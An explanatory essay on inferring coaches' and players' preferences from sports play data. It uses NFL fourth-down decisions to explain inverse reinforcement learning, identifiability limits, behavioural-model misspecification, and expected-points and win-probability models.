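# Inferring what decision makers value from sports play data, and where the inference fails

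## Play data, action values and preferences

Play data are records of sports matches. An event log has one row for each action, such as a pass or a shot, while tracking data give the positions of the players and the ball many times a second. Analysts use these records to estimate how much an action changes a team's prospects of scoring or winning. Some also try to infer what the players and coaches want. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study the same problem, partly because they hope to build systems that can infer people's aims from their behaviour.

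### One decision, two questions

On January 25, 2026, the Denver Broncos led the New England Patriots 7–0 early in the second quarter of a playoff game whose winner would go to the Super Bowl, the National Football League (NFL) final. Denver was 14 yards from New England's goal line and had one attempt left to gain one yard. According to *Sean Payton's gamble* (Associated Press, 2026), head coach Sean Payton passed up a 31-yard kick worth three points and had his backup quarterback throw a pass instead. The pass fell incomplete, and Denver lost 10–7.

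In American football, the team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance it ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more. If the fourth attempt falls short, the opponents take over the ball where it lies, so before a fourth down the coach has to decide whether to risk it. He can punt, kicking the ball far downfield so that the opponents take over a long way from the goal they are attacking. If he is close enough, he can try a field goal, a kick between two upright posts that scores three points, though a miss hands over the ball. Or he can "go for it" and run an ordinary play to gain the missing yards, which keeps alive the chance of a touchdown, worth six points plus a bonus attempt. Denver faced "fourth-and-1 at the 14", a fourth down with one yard to gain, 14 yards from the opponents' goal line. A punt made no sense from there, so Payton's realistic options were to try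 a field goal or go for it.

Public models disagreed about which of the two gave Denver the better chance of winning, as NESN's *Did Sean Payton Mess Up With Controversial Decision Vs Patriots* (2026) reported. ESPN's model estimated that the attempt raised Denver's chance of winning from 67.2 to 69.3 percent, while a model run by Ben Baldwin of The Athletic estimated that it lowered the chance from 66 to 64 percent. Differences this small may be within the models' error. For another choice between going for it and kicking, by the Atlanta Falcons in September 2024, Brill and Wyner (2024) calculated a 90 percent confidence interval for the gain from going for it that ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 8. The well-known finding that coaches are too cautious on fourth down concerns averages over many decisions, and the better choice in a single case can still be uncertain.

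The analyst can also ask what Payton was trying to achieve. Sports Illustrated's *Sean Payton Explains Critical Decision to Go for Fourth Down* quoted him as saying that his team had momentum, that he wanted "to get up 14", and that he was watching how his defense was playing. These reasons fit a coach who wanted only to win, but they fit equally well a coach who also enjoyed boldness or wanted to show faith in his players. An event log would not show which is true, because it records the situation, the choice and the result but not the reasons. Some coaches may have no calculation to report. Smith (2026), in *Dan Campbell*, reported that the Detroit Lions' coach does no big study of fourth downs: "it's just what I believe in".

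### What "value" can mean

Discussions of sports data use "value" to mean an action's worth to the team, what the person choosing it was pursuing, or sometimes what that person would stand by after thinking it over. These can differ, as when a pass greatly improves a team's chances but the passer cares mainly about his next contract.

Work on ice hockey illustrates the first two senses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, by Luo, Schulte and Poupart, describes earlier methods that take the players' aim from the rules of the game. These methods give a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 for anything else, then calculate how each action changes the chance of a goal. The paper's own method infers part of the aim from how professionals play. It estimates an internal reward function, which is a set of numbers for the situations that the players seem to want to be in.

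Inferring what a person would endorse on reflection is harder. Two days after the game, Payton said that the play he had called irked him more than the decision to go for it, according to Denver Sports' *Sean Payton says fourth-down call is a moment ‘wish you had back’*. A row of play data could not record that distinction, but regret after a defeat is also poor evidence, because by then he knew the result. A snowstorm had made points scarce in the second half. "You don't know how a game is going to unfold," he said in the league's account, *Broncos HC Sean Payton laments first-half mistakes in tight loss to Patriots*.

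From here on, "action value" means an action's worth to the team. "Reward" and "preferences" both mean the aims the decision maker is acting on, whether or not that person would endorse them on reflection.

### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model such choices as a Markov decision process (MDP), which represents a sequence of decisions. Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) built one for fourth downs in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*. Each state summarizes the situation by the team with the ball, the down, the field position in ten-yard bands and the yards still needed. The actions are to go for it, try a field goal or punt. Transition probabilities, which the researchers estimated from play data, give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward function assigns 6.95 points to a touchdown (six plus the league-average return from the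 bonus attempt), 3 to a field goal and −2 to a safety, which a team concedes when the defense stops its ball carrier behind his own goal line. The signs reverse when the opponents score. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

An example with invented numbers shows how these parts fit together. Suppose a kick from the 14-yard line succeeds nine times in ten, and going for it gains the yard seven times in ten. If the team gains the yard, it gets a new set of downs, from which it scores a touchdown with probability 0.6, a field goal with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. The example leaves out what the opponents do afterwards.

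The value function, V(s), is the total reward a team can expect from state s onward if it follows a given policy. For the state with the new set of downs, V is 0.6 × 6.95 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.07 points. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total reward the team can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q is 0.9 × 3 = 2.70 points for the kick and 0.7 × 5.07 = 3.55 points for going for it.

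Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. In the example, the kick's reward comes immediately, while the reward for going for it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, the value Luo and colleagues use for hockey, going for it is worth 3.19 points, still more than the kick. Changing only γ, to 0.7, lowers this to 2.48 points and makes the kick the better choice.

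Q measures an action's value when the rewards are official points. The same calculation measures how attractive the action is to the coach when it uses the coach's own rewards, which might include a penalty for public embarrassment.

### From behaviour back to rewards

Sandholtz and colleagues use the term "forward problem" for working out the best action from known rewards. The inverse problem is to work out which objective would account for the observed actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, estimates a reward function from observed behaviour. Sandholtz and colleagues chose inverse optimisation, which assumes that the observed choices are optimal, or as near to optimal as the data allow, and searches for the objective that makes them so.

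Both methods need an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest is optimal choice, in which the person always takes an action with the highest Q-value. Under this model, if a coach always goes for it in the example, we can infer that he ranks going for it at least as high as kicking, but not how much higher. If he sometimes kicks and sometimes goes for it in the same state, his choices can be optimal only if both options have exactly the same Q-value.

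Real coaches do vary, so many researchers assume noisy choice instead. The standard version is Boltzmann-rational choice, which *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives in this form:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q∗(s, a))

Here P(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, ∝ means "is proportional to", and Q∗ is the Q-function of someone who chooses optimally from the next step on. β sets how closely the person's choices follow the Q-values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, their choices approach the optimal ones. In the example with γ = 0.9, a coach with β = 1 goes for it about 62 percent of the time, and a coach with β = 5 about 92 percent.

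IRL reverses this calculation. Suppose an analyst sees a coach go for it 62 percent of the time and assumes β = 1. The analyst deduces a gap of about half a point between the two Q-values, then looks for rewards that would produce that gap. Usually more than one set of rewards would, even with perfect data.

Skalse and Abate point out that these behavioural models are far simpler than people. Most IRL work, for example, assumes that people discount future rewards by a constant factor at every step, while much behavioural research suggests that they do not. If such a simplification leads to a wrong reward function, the error is acceptable to someone who wants a program to imitate a skilled player, as long as the imitation is good, but not to someone who wants to know what the player cares about.

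### Sport as a test case

Sport has advantages for this kind of inference that few other fields offer. The official objective is to win, and points and goals count towards winning, so a researcher can compare an inferred reward function with a publicly known aim. This is rarely possible for the aims people pursue at work or at home. The decision makers are also skilled, have strong reasons to choose well, and face similar choices repeatedly. Sandholtz and colleagues drew on nine NFL seasons, and Luo and colleagues on more than 4.5 million hockey events from a single season.

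Measurement has also improved, so researchers can sometimes check what an older record missed. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, notes that the traditional NFL record had one row per play, or about 160 observations a game, and that the public version did not list most of the 22 players on the field. In 2016 the league put radio chips in every player's shoulder pads. The chips report positions about ten times a second, so a game now yields roughly 300,000 observations.

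Play data also has real drawbacks, because opponents respond to one another. Lopez stresses that a substitution on one side prompts a substitution on the other, and that a defensive formation leads the offense to change its play. Luo and colleagues add that successful teams take advantage when an opponent plays below its best. An action's value therefore depends on how others expect a team to behave. If every coach began to go for it on fourth-and-1, defenses would prepare, and success rates from years when coaches were more cautious would become a poor guide.

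Coaches and players also have careers to protect. A coach who can lose his job has reason to care about avoiding blame as well as winning, and fear of blame can push him toward kicking or away from it. Commentators quoted by the Associated Press attacked Payton for refusing the field goal, and some of them also complained that coaches who kick now look like failures or cowards. When a coach doesn't make the choice most likely to win, he may therefore be pursuing a private aim, which the official objective does not help identify.

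Finally, the rules limit what anyone can choose. NFL teams have 40 seconds between most plays and three timeouts in each half. Payton called a timeout before his fourth down. In the Denver Sports report, he later recalled that officials used to stop play to measure the distance, which gave a coach time to think. A hurried choice among a few options is weak evidence of what the same person would want with more time or more options.

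### Confounding, unobserved context and suboptimal demonstrators

Three problems recur in attempts to read values from play data, and they call for different remedies.

Confounding arises when something affects both the choice and its outcome. Lopez's example is the old argument that NFL teams should pass more and run less. Coaches call passes partly based on how good their quarterback is, and a good quarterback also makes passes more successful. The average recorded pass may therefore overstate how well a pass would have worked for a weaker team that chose to run. This error distorts the estimated action value, even if the analyst knows every coach's aims. An analyst with a good measure of quarterback skill can correct for it by comparing plays with similarly skilled quarterbacks.

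Unobserved context is information that the decision maker had but the data lack. League staff round the distance needed for a first down, so "fourth-and-1" can mean anything from a fraction of an inch to just under two yards. The coach can see the actual distance. Using tracking data, Lopez found that teams that went for it on fourth-and-1 typically had 0.70 yards to go, against 0.98 yards for teams that kicked. Two coaches with identical preferences could therefore make different choices in situations that the event log records as the same, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that one coach was more willing to take risks. The missing distance also affects the chance of success, so it confounds estimates of action value as well.

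A demonstrator is a person whose behaviour serves as evidence of a reward function, and a suboptimal demonstrator is one who chooses badly by his own standards. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates a person who moves across a grid, plans only a few steps ahead, and heads for a poor reward nearby because the better one lies beyond the planning horizon. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the distant one. The same error arises in the fourth-down example if the coach looks only one play ahead. He expects 2.70 points from the kick and none from going for it, so he always kicks, and an analyst who credits him with full foresight will infer that he especially values field goals. More detailed records would not correct this mistake, because the data are already complete and the behavioural model is wrong.

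## What a record of choices can and cannot determine

Even if an analyst had an unlimited record of one coach's decisions that included every relevant fact, and knew that the coach always chose what was best by his own standards, many different reward functions would fit the record. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely, and reward functions are usually not identifiable from choices alone. How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict and what the analyst is willing to assume about how the coach decides.

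### Rewards that leave no trace

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They used the term degeneracy to describe how a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything. A coach who gains nothing from any outcome does equally well whatever he chooses, so every policy is optimal, including the one in the record. Lecture slides by Mario Martin note that a zero reward satisfies all the constraints in Ng and Russell's method. To address this, Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This yields one answer, but it is not guaranteed to match a real coach's rewards.

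Economists exclude the zero reward by assuming that a shopper always wants more of each good, which rules out a constant utility. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out Afriat's theorem, which gives a test for whether a list of purchases at known prices fits a shopper who maximises some utility function of this kind within a budget. Someone who buys basket A on Monday when B is cheaper, then B on Tuesday when A is cheaper, fails this test because no such function fits both choices. If the purchases pass, the theorem gives a set of utility functions that fit them. Any transformation that keeps the order of the baskets fits equally well, so the record can show that the shopper prefers A to B, but not by how much.

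In sequential decisions there is a subtler ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied a change to the reward function now known as potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state, and the potential Φ assigns any number at all to each state. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

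[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the coach cannot change where he starts. Every action's Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. Boltzmann-rational choice probabilities also stay the same, because they depend only on differences between Q-values.

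A coach might get a thrill worth one point whenever his team reaches a fourth down, and a let-down worth one point when the down is over. Without discounting, the two cancel, so no record of his choices could reveal either. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved conversely that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change to the rewards that is sure to preserve the optimal policy when nothing more is known about the environment.

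Recent theorems establish the same limit for decision makers whose choices are noisy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that all the reward functions that produce a given set of noisy choices differ only by a shift of this kind in each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones, and adds that the record cannot determine the rewards for anything that never happens. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to narrow the set by assuming that the true reward has a simple structure, such as being zero almost everywhere. Official scoring in soccer or hockey has that structure, but a coach's fear of criticism might not.

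### Why would a coach punt?

Potential shaping hides differences in reward that don't affect behaviour in the situation at hand. A hypothetical fourth down shows a more troublesome ambiguity, where rival explanations lead to different predictions about what the coach would do next.

Going for it succeeds with probability 0.55. Counting what both teams can expect to score afterwards, success is worth +1.5 points to the team, failure is worth −2.0 and a punt is worth −0.5. On average, going for it is worth 0.55 × 1.5 − 0.45 × 2.0 = −0.075 points, which is 0.425 more than punting. The coach punts anyway, and he usually punts in the other recorded cases of the same situation.

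He may not be maximising the average. Some people judge a gamble by how it turns out in a fairly bad case, which a quantile makes precise. The 0.40 quantile of a gamble is the lowest result that the gamble has at least a 40 percent chance of not exceeding. Going for it ends at −2.0 with probability 0.45, so every quantile up to and including 0.45 is −2.0, and every higher one is +1.5. The punt is worth −0.5 at every quantile. A coach who maximises a quantile at or below 0.45 therefore punts. (Sandholtz and colleagues estimated such quantiles for real coaches.)

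Or the coach may know something that the record lacks, such as a long yard to gain or an injured blocker. Lopez's hidden yardage is an example of such missing information. If the true chance of success is p, going for it is worth 1.5p − 2.0(1 − p), which is less than the −0.5 from punting when p is below 3/7, or about 0.43. A coach who cares only about points will therefore punt when he correctly judges that p is below this threshold.

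Personal blame for failure would have the same effect. Suppose the coach counts the blame for a failed attempt as a loss of c points, on top of what the team loses. Going for it is then worth −0.075 − 0.45c to him, so he prefers the punt if c is above 0.425/0.45, or about 0.94.

Finally, the coach may be wrong about the chance of success. If he believes it is 0.40 when it is really 0.55, he makes the same calculation and reaches the same decision as a well-informed coach who faces a true chance of 0.40.

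Random error around the true values is not enough. With only these two options, Boltzmann-rational choice gives

P(punt) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.425β))

At β = 0 the coach punts half the time, at β = 1 about 40 percent of the time, and at β = 5 about 11 percent. No β of zero or more makes him punt more than half the time, so if he punts 80 percent of the time, something else must be making him favor the punt.

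Even an analyst who is sure that the tilt toward punting comes from a private penalty on failure, c, cannot tell how large c is without knowing β. If a coach punts 80 percent of the time, four times as often as going for it, the two Q-values must differ by (ln 4)/β, which makes c equal to (0.425 + 1.386/β)/0.45. That is about 4.0 points if β is 1 and about 1.6 points if β is 5. The same record therefore fits a coach who dreads failure and chooses erratically (low β) or one who minds it moderately and chooses carefully (high β).

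The coach might also punt out of habit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people choosing between pairs of options, where each choice depends on how closely they attend to the values and on a default that pulls them toward one option regardless of the values. It proves that any set of values can fit the observed frequencies if the defaults are free to adjust. For the punting coach, the true point values fit perfectly with β = 1 and a default of 1.81 in favour of the punt. The theorem holds for any number of comparisons, so neither more records of the same kind nor a larger model would help determine the values.

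### Changing the situation

These explanations fit one record equally well, but they concern different things, so they predict different choices after certain changes. The table shows what the coach would do after a single change under a specific version of each explanation.

| Why he punts now | Success becomes worth +4.0 | Failure stops costing him anything personally | He learns the true chance of success |
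|---|---|---|---|
| He maximises the 0.40 quantile | Punts | Punts | Punts |
| The true chance is 0.40, and he knows it | Goes for it | Punts | Punts |
| Failure costs him 1.0 point of blame | Goes for it | Goes for it | Punts |
| He believes 0.40, but the true chance is 0.55 | Goes for it | Punts | Goes for it |

No two rows are the same. The quantile coach punts in all three columns, and a larger prize doesn't change his choice because it doesn't improve the bad outcome he judges by. For the coach who fears blame, going for it with the larger prize is worth 0.55 × 4.0 − 0.45 × 3.0 = 0.85 points, far more than the punt. A coach with a fixed habit of punting would make the same three choices as the quantile coach, so telling them apart would take another change, such as raising the chance of success to 0.65. The 0.40 quantile of going for it would then be +1.5, and only the quantile coach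 would switch.

Such clean changes are rare in a real season. When a team is losing late in a game, success is worth more, but so is a reputation for courage, and a coach with a secure job may also be a better judge of his team's chances. An analyst who attributes everything to reward will misread the coach. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of similar work on how people choose routes and activities, warns that when a model omits relevant states, the learned reward can include people's beliefs and constraints. In the example, an unrecorded injury would appear in the estimates as fear of blame.

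### The economists' version

Economists study the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, which means estimating preferences from sequences of choices among a few options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. In the standard economic model, which John Rust introduced in 1987, each option carries an extra payoff, or "shock", that the person sees and the researcher does not. The person picks the best option after taking the shocks into account, and never chooses at random. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the choices look to the researcher as if they came from a Boltzmann formula.

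Machine-learning researchers derive the same formula by modelling a person who has no hidden information but likes to vary his choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the two models produce identical records. When a coach sometimes punts and sometimes goes for it in the same recorded situation, these data cannot show whether he is responding to facts missing from the record or simply likes variety. Neither model explains how the coach who punts 80 percent of the time could care only about points, because the shocks favour each option equally on average and so can't produce a consistent lean toward punting.

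The rewards are not identifiable here because there are more of them than there are independent choice probabilities in the record. With 100 states and three actions, there are 300 rewards to find but only 200 independent probabilities, because the three probabilities in each state must sum to one. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which is the freedom that the potential Φ(s) describes. As Kang explains, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the researcher can close this gap by assuming that the reward for one "anchor" action is already known in every state. If the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the distribution of the shocks are also known, the choices determine all the other rewards.

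When modeling fourth-down decisions, an analyst might set the immediate reward for punting to zero. Rawat and Rust call such an assumption "far from innocuous". If the home crowd boos every punt and the coach minds, the error will shift the estimated rewards for his other options. The model will still match his past choices perfectly, so the analyst can't detect the error by checking the fit.

They illustrate the danger with a trivial estimator that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. For the coach who punts 80 percent of the time, the reward is −0.22 for a punt and −1.61 for going for it, regardless of the outcome. These rewards reproduce his record exactly, as does a model with a private cost of 4.0 points and β = 1. If the chance of success rises from 0.55 to 0.95, the trivial rewards still predict that he will go for it 20 percent of the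 time, while the private-cost model predicts about 84 percent. Two reward functions can therefore fit the same record equally well but give very different predictions when the transition probabilities change.

Observing behaviour in the new conditions would therefore show which reward function was wrong. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 theorem by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing a person in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities identifies the rewards up to a constant, provided that the person's preferences and way of choosing stay the same. In sport, rule changes and moves between leagues might come close to meeting these conditions. Other work in the survey shows that some predictions are reliable even when the rewards remain ambiguous, because every candidate reward function implies the same answer.

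Rewards are harder to infer when opponents adapt. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that observing a single fixed pair of strategies, one for each side, can leave the rewards too ambiguous even to predict how the players would respond strategically. An exact estimate also requires more data as the rarest action becomes rarer, exponentially more in the worst case. This is a problem in a sport where surprise plays work partly because teams seldom use them.

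### Mistakes or preferences?

A researcher who is confident about the reward can instead infer beliefs from choices. Rawat and Rust describe work on professional tennis servers in which the reward is 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With that reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form of the servers' beliefs, researchers can infer from their choices of serve direction how they think each direction affects their chances. This inference assumes that servers care only about winning the game.

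Ashesh Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) needs a weaker assumption. It studies people such as judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial partly by predicting who will misbehave. A judge's preferences can remain unknown, but some recorded characteristics must affect the prediction without directly affecting those preferences. Judges also have private information, and nobody sees how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Rambachan uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to bound these missing outcomes. He estimated that at least 20 percent of the New York City judges he studied made systematic prediction mistakes.

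The punting coach shows why such a test can work. A coach with a fixed private cost c goes for it whenever the chance of success exceeds (1.5 + c)/(3.5 + c), and a quantile coach also has a cut-off. If a coach regularly went for it at 0.45 and punted at 0.65, with the same points at stake and nothing hidden, neither explanation would account for his choices, and he would be misjudging his chances. But a coach who punts at everything below 0.65 might just have a large c, so the test could not show that he is misjudging them. Football also lacks the random assignment found in the courts.

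### Aims and planning methods

All these tests assume something about how the person decides. They assume, for example, that the quantile coach in the table keeps maximising the same quantile after the prize grows, and that the mistaken coach uses the corrected probability sensibly. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without any such assumption.

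Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the record if p(R) is the observed policy. They assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so a failure to identify the reward function cannot be due to a lack of data.

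Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner that turns rewards into actions could be one that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. The coach's choices are therefore compatible with wanting to win, to lose or to see as many punts as possible. Whatever someone acting on the coach's behalf does, some compatible reward function makes the resulting loss at least half as bad as the worst possible loss.

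Scientists usually deal with such freedom by preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor). Mindermann and Armstrong measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that preferring simple pairs favours absurd accounts. In these accounts, the coach cares about nothing and follows his policy mechanically, values each choice he makes purely for its own sake, or hates each of those choices and always picks what he hates most. All three are close to the shortest possible, because any compatible pair must contain enough information to generate the policy, and these need little more than that.

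The account that most people would believe is longer. In it, the coach wants to win, dislikes blame, and underestimates his chances by certain amounts in certain circumstances. Mindermann and Armstrong argued that reasonable accounts are longer but did not prove it, because there is no formal definition of a reasonable account. As evidence, they cited how detailed known human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

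A separate result does not depend on a judgement about what is reasonable. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A coach who wants to win and chooses fairly well therefore makes the same choices as one who wants to lose and is bad at it, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

Program length depends on the programming language, and some language could express the believable account in a single letter. The paper therefore limits its claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short. That seems fair, because a language designed to favour the right answer would already contain the assumption the observer hoped to avoid.

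Watching the coach in more situations does not by itself solve this problem, although it can solve the one that potential shaping creates. A planner can have a different way of choosing for every situation, so some planner will always maximise a low quantile until the prize reaches 4.0 points and then do something else.

Mindermann and Armstrong did not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People do it constantly and often agree with one another, which suggests that they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, or beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Sport offers an unusually good assumption of this kind, which is that coaches want to win, at least in part. Few people would seriously consider the possibility that Sean Payton was trying to lose a playoff game.

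Other researchers put known biases into the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate's review describes some models of people who discount the future inconsistently and others of people who are sensitive to risk. This helps if the analyst picks the right bias. An analyst who assumes that a coach is cautious by temperament will mistake a choice made because a blocker was injured for caution.

Analysts can also learn the behavioural model from tasks where people's goals are already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses. A researcher could pay coaches to make fourth-down decisions in a simulator, see how they depart from the best choices, and use that pattern to interpret their real decisions. But the pattern may not hold in real games, where coaches decide in front of a full stadium.

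Other kinds of evidence can also help, including what people say and how they rank options when asked. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) provides a general framework for working out when combining sources removes ambiguity. A source helps if it distinguishes reward functions that the other sources do not. For example, observing more punts would not distinguish the coach who misjudged the chances from the one who feared blame, but an honest answer to "What did you think your chances were?" would.

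### How accurate must the behavioural model be?

All these replies supply a behavioural model, and any such model will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the common models can tolerate under two standards of success. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

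The assumption of optimal choice is the most fragile, since it is not robust to any misspecification. If a coach prefers to go for it but punts by mistake one time in ten, an analyst who assumes optimal choice will conclude that the coach is indifferent between the two. An analyst who uses the Boltzmann model will correctly infer the coach's preference.

By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, whatever the exact pattern of errors. By the stronger standard, the model can be wrong only about β. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a wrong β changed the size of the private cost but not the conclusion that the coach preferred to punt. Skalse and Abate place a third model, maximal causal entropy, between the other two. It is the machine-learning version of the economists' model, in which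 a person likes to vary his choices and takes that future variety into account when he plans.

The condition for the Boltzmann model does not hold when the coach is consistently biased. If he punts 80 percent of the time because he misjudges his chances, his most frequent choice is not his best one, and the analyst will infer that he wants to punt. Occasional mistakes have little effect on the inference, but the analyst cannot tell a consistent bias from a preference using the choices alone.

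All three models are sensitive to errors in the discount factor and the transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. If the analyst's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, none of the three models can guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

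Potential shaping explains the first result. The added terms cancel only under the discount factor used to construct them. Suppose the analyst assumes 0.99 and the coach's own factor is 0.98. A shaping term that cancels for the analyst then leaves an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step when the coach adds up his rewards. If Φ(s′) is 1,000, that is 10 points, more than a touchdown. The error has no limit because the potential can be any size.

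An error of two percentage points in the analyst's estimate of a transition probability can reverse the predicted choice. Suppose the stakes in the fourth-down example were much larger, with success worth +10.5 points and failure −13.0. At a 0.55 chance of success, going for it is still worth −0.075, so the analyst cannot use the record to distinguish these rewards from the original ones. At 0.53, going for it is worth −0.545 with the larger stakes, which is worse than a punt, but −0.145 with the original rewards, which is better than a punt.

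The 2024 paper also found that small errors in the observed policy can have large effects on the inferred preferences. Two coaches with weak, opposite preferences might punt 51 and 49 percent of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take thousands of decisions, and no coach faces the same fourth down that often.

These theorems describe the worst-case error rather than the typical one. Nobody would seriously propose a potential of 1,000 points or a loss of 13 points for a failed fourth down. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of the bad cases, as long as the candidates still include the true one. In sport, the official points can help narrow the candidates, and play data can supply estimates of the transition probabilities. An analyst who fixes the value of a touchdown at 6.95 points and considers only a modest private penalty for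 failure rules out most extreme errors. But if the coach is acting on a fact missing from the record, the candidates will not include the true explanation.

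## Valuing actions by what happened next

Much of sports analytics takes the reward from the rulebook, as points, goals or wins, and estimates how much each action changes a team's chances of earning it. The analyst does not have to infer a reward function from what players and coaches do, so the ambiguities of the inverse problem do not arise. But the estimates are hard to interpret, because an action's average result depends on who chose it, when they chose it and how everyone played afterwards.

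### Expected points

A team's expected points are the points it can expect to gain from its current situation, minus those it can expect to concede, up to a cut-off such as the next score. Simple averaging works in baseball, where the cut-off is the end of the inning, because three bases, each occupied or empty, and zero, one or two outs make only 24 basic situations. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) describes a football version from 1971, in which Carter and Machol divided the field into ten-yard strips and averaged the next score for each strip. A first down five yards from the opponents' goal line was worth 6.041 points, while one 95 yards away was worth −1.245 because the opponents were more likely to score next.

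Averaging fails once the analyst wants more detail. Field position, down and seconds left in the half alone give more than seven million combinations (Brill, Yee and colleagues, 2024, *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics*). One way around this is to model a drive (one team's spell with the ball) as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

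An invented drive has two states, "far" and "near", each at the start of a new set of downs. From far, the team earns another set of downs but stays far with probability 0.2, reaches near with probability 0.4, and otherwise gives up the ball without scoring. From near, it stays near with probability 0.3, scores a touchdown with probability 0.3 or a field goal with probability 0.2, and otherwise gets nothing. If a touchdown counts as 7 points, the values of the two states satisfy

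V(near) = 0.3 × V(near) + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 3

V(far) = 0.2 × V(far) + 0.4 × V(near)

The first equation gives 3.86 points and the second 1.93. A play that moves the team from far to near therefore raises its expected points by 1.93, a difference that *nflWAR* (2018) calls expected points added.

Chan, Fernandes and Puterman (2021) derived values of this kind for the real game in *Points Gained in Football*. Sandholtz and colleagues used the solution from that paper, which also accounts for what happens after possession changes. They took the transition probabilities from what NFL teams did on average, so the values depend on coaches' habits. In the example, a team in the far state gives up the ball on 40 percent of its sets of downs, including every time its coach chose to punt. If coaches punt too often, the far state's value of 1.93 is its value to teams that make that mistake.

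The averages also depend on which teams supply the plays. Brill, Yee and colleagues found that teams favoured by more than three points ran 32 percent of plays, while teams expected to lose by more than three ran 26 percent. The stronger group also scored 0.7 more points per drive. A model that ignores team strength therefore overestimates what an average team can expect. To correct this, the researchers include the bookmakers' predicted margin in the model and then set it to zero. The bias can also run in the opposite direction, since Brill and Wyner found that weaker teams make more of the fourth-and-five attempts.

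### Win probability and its margin of error

Teams want to win, and more points on average do not always help. A field goal is of little use to a team that trails by four with seconds left. Many analysts therefore estimate win probability, the chance that the team with the ball wins the game given the score, time, field position and other facts. To compare choices on fourth down, they work out which situations each choice could lead to. For a field goal attempt,

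WP(kick) = P(make) × WP(after a make) + P(miss) × WP(after a miss)

The value of going for it has the same form, with success and failure in place of a make and a miss. The value of a punt is one minus the opponents' win probability from where they take over.

Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, built such a model and asked how far anyone should trust its recommendations. Their main dataset has 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021, but the plays come from 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares that game's result. According to a simulation they cite, the dataset therefore contains about half as much information as it would if each play had an independent result.

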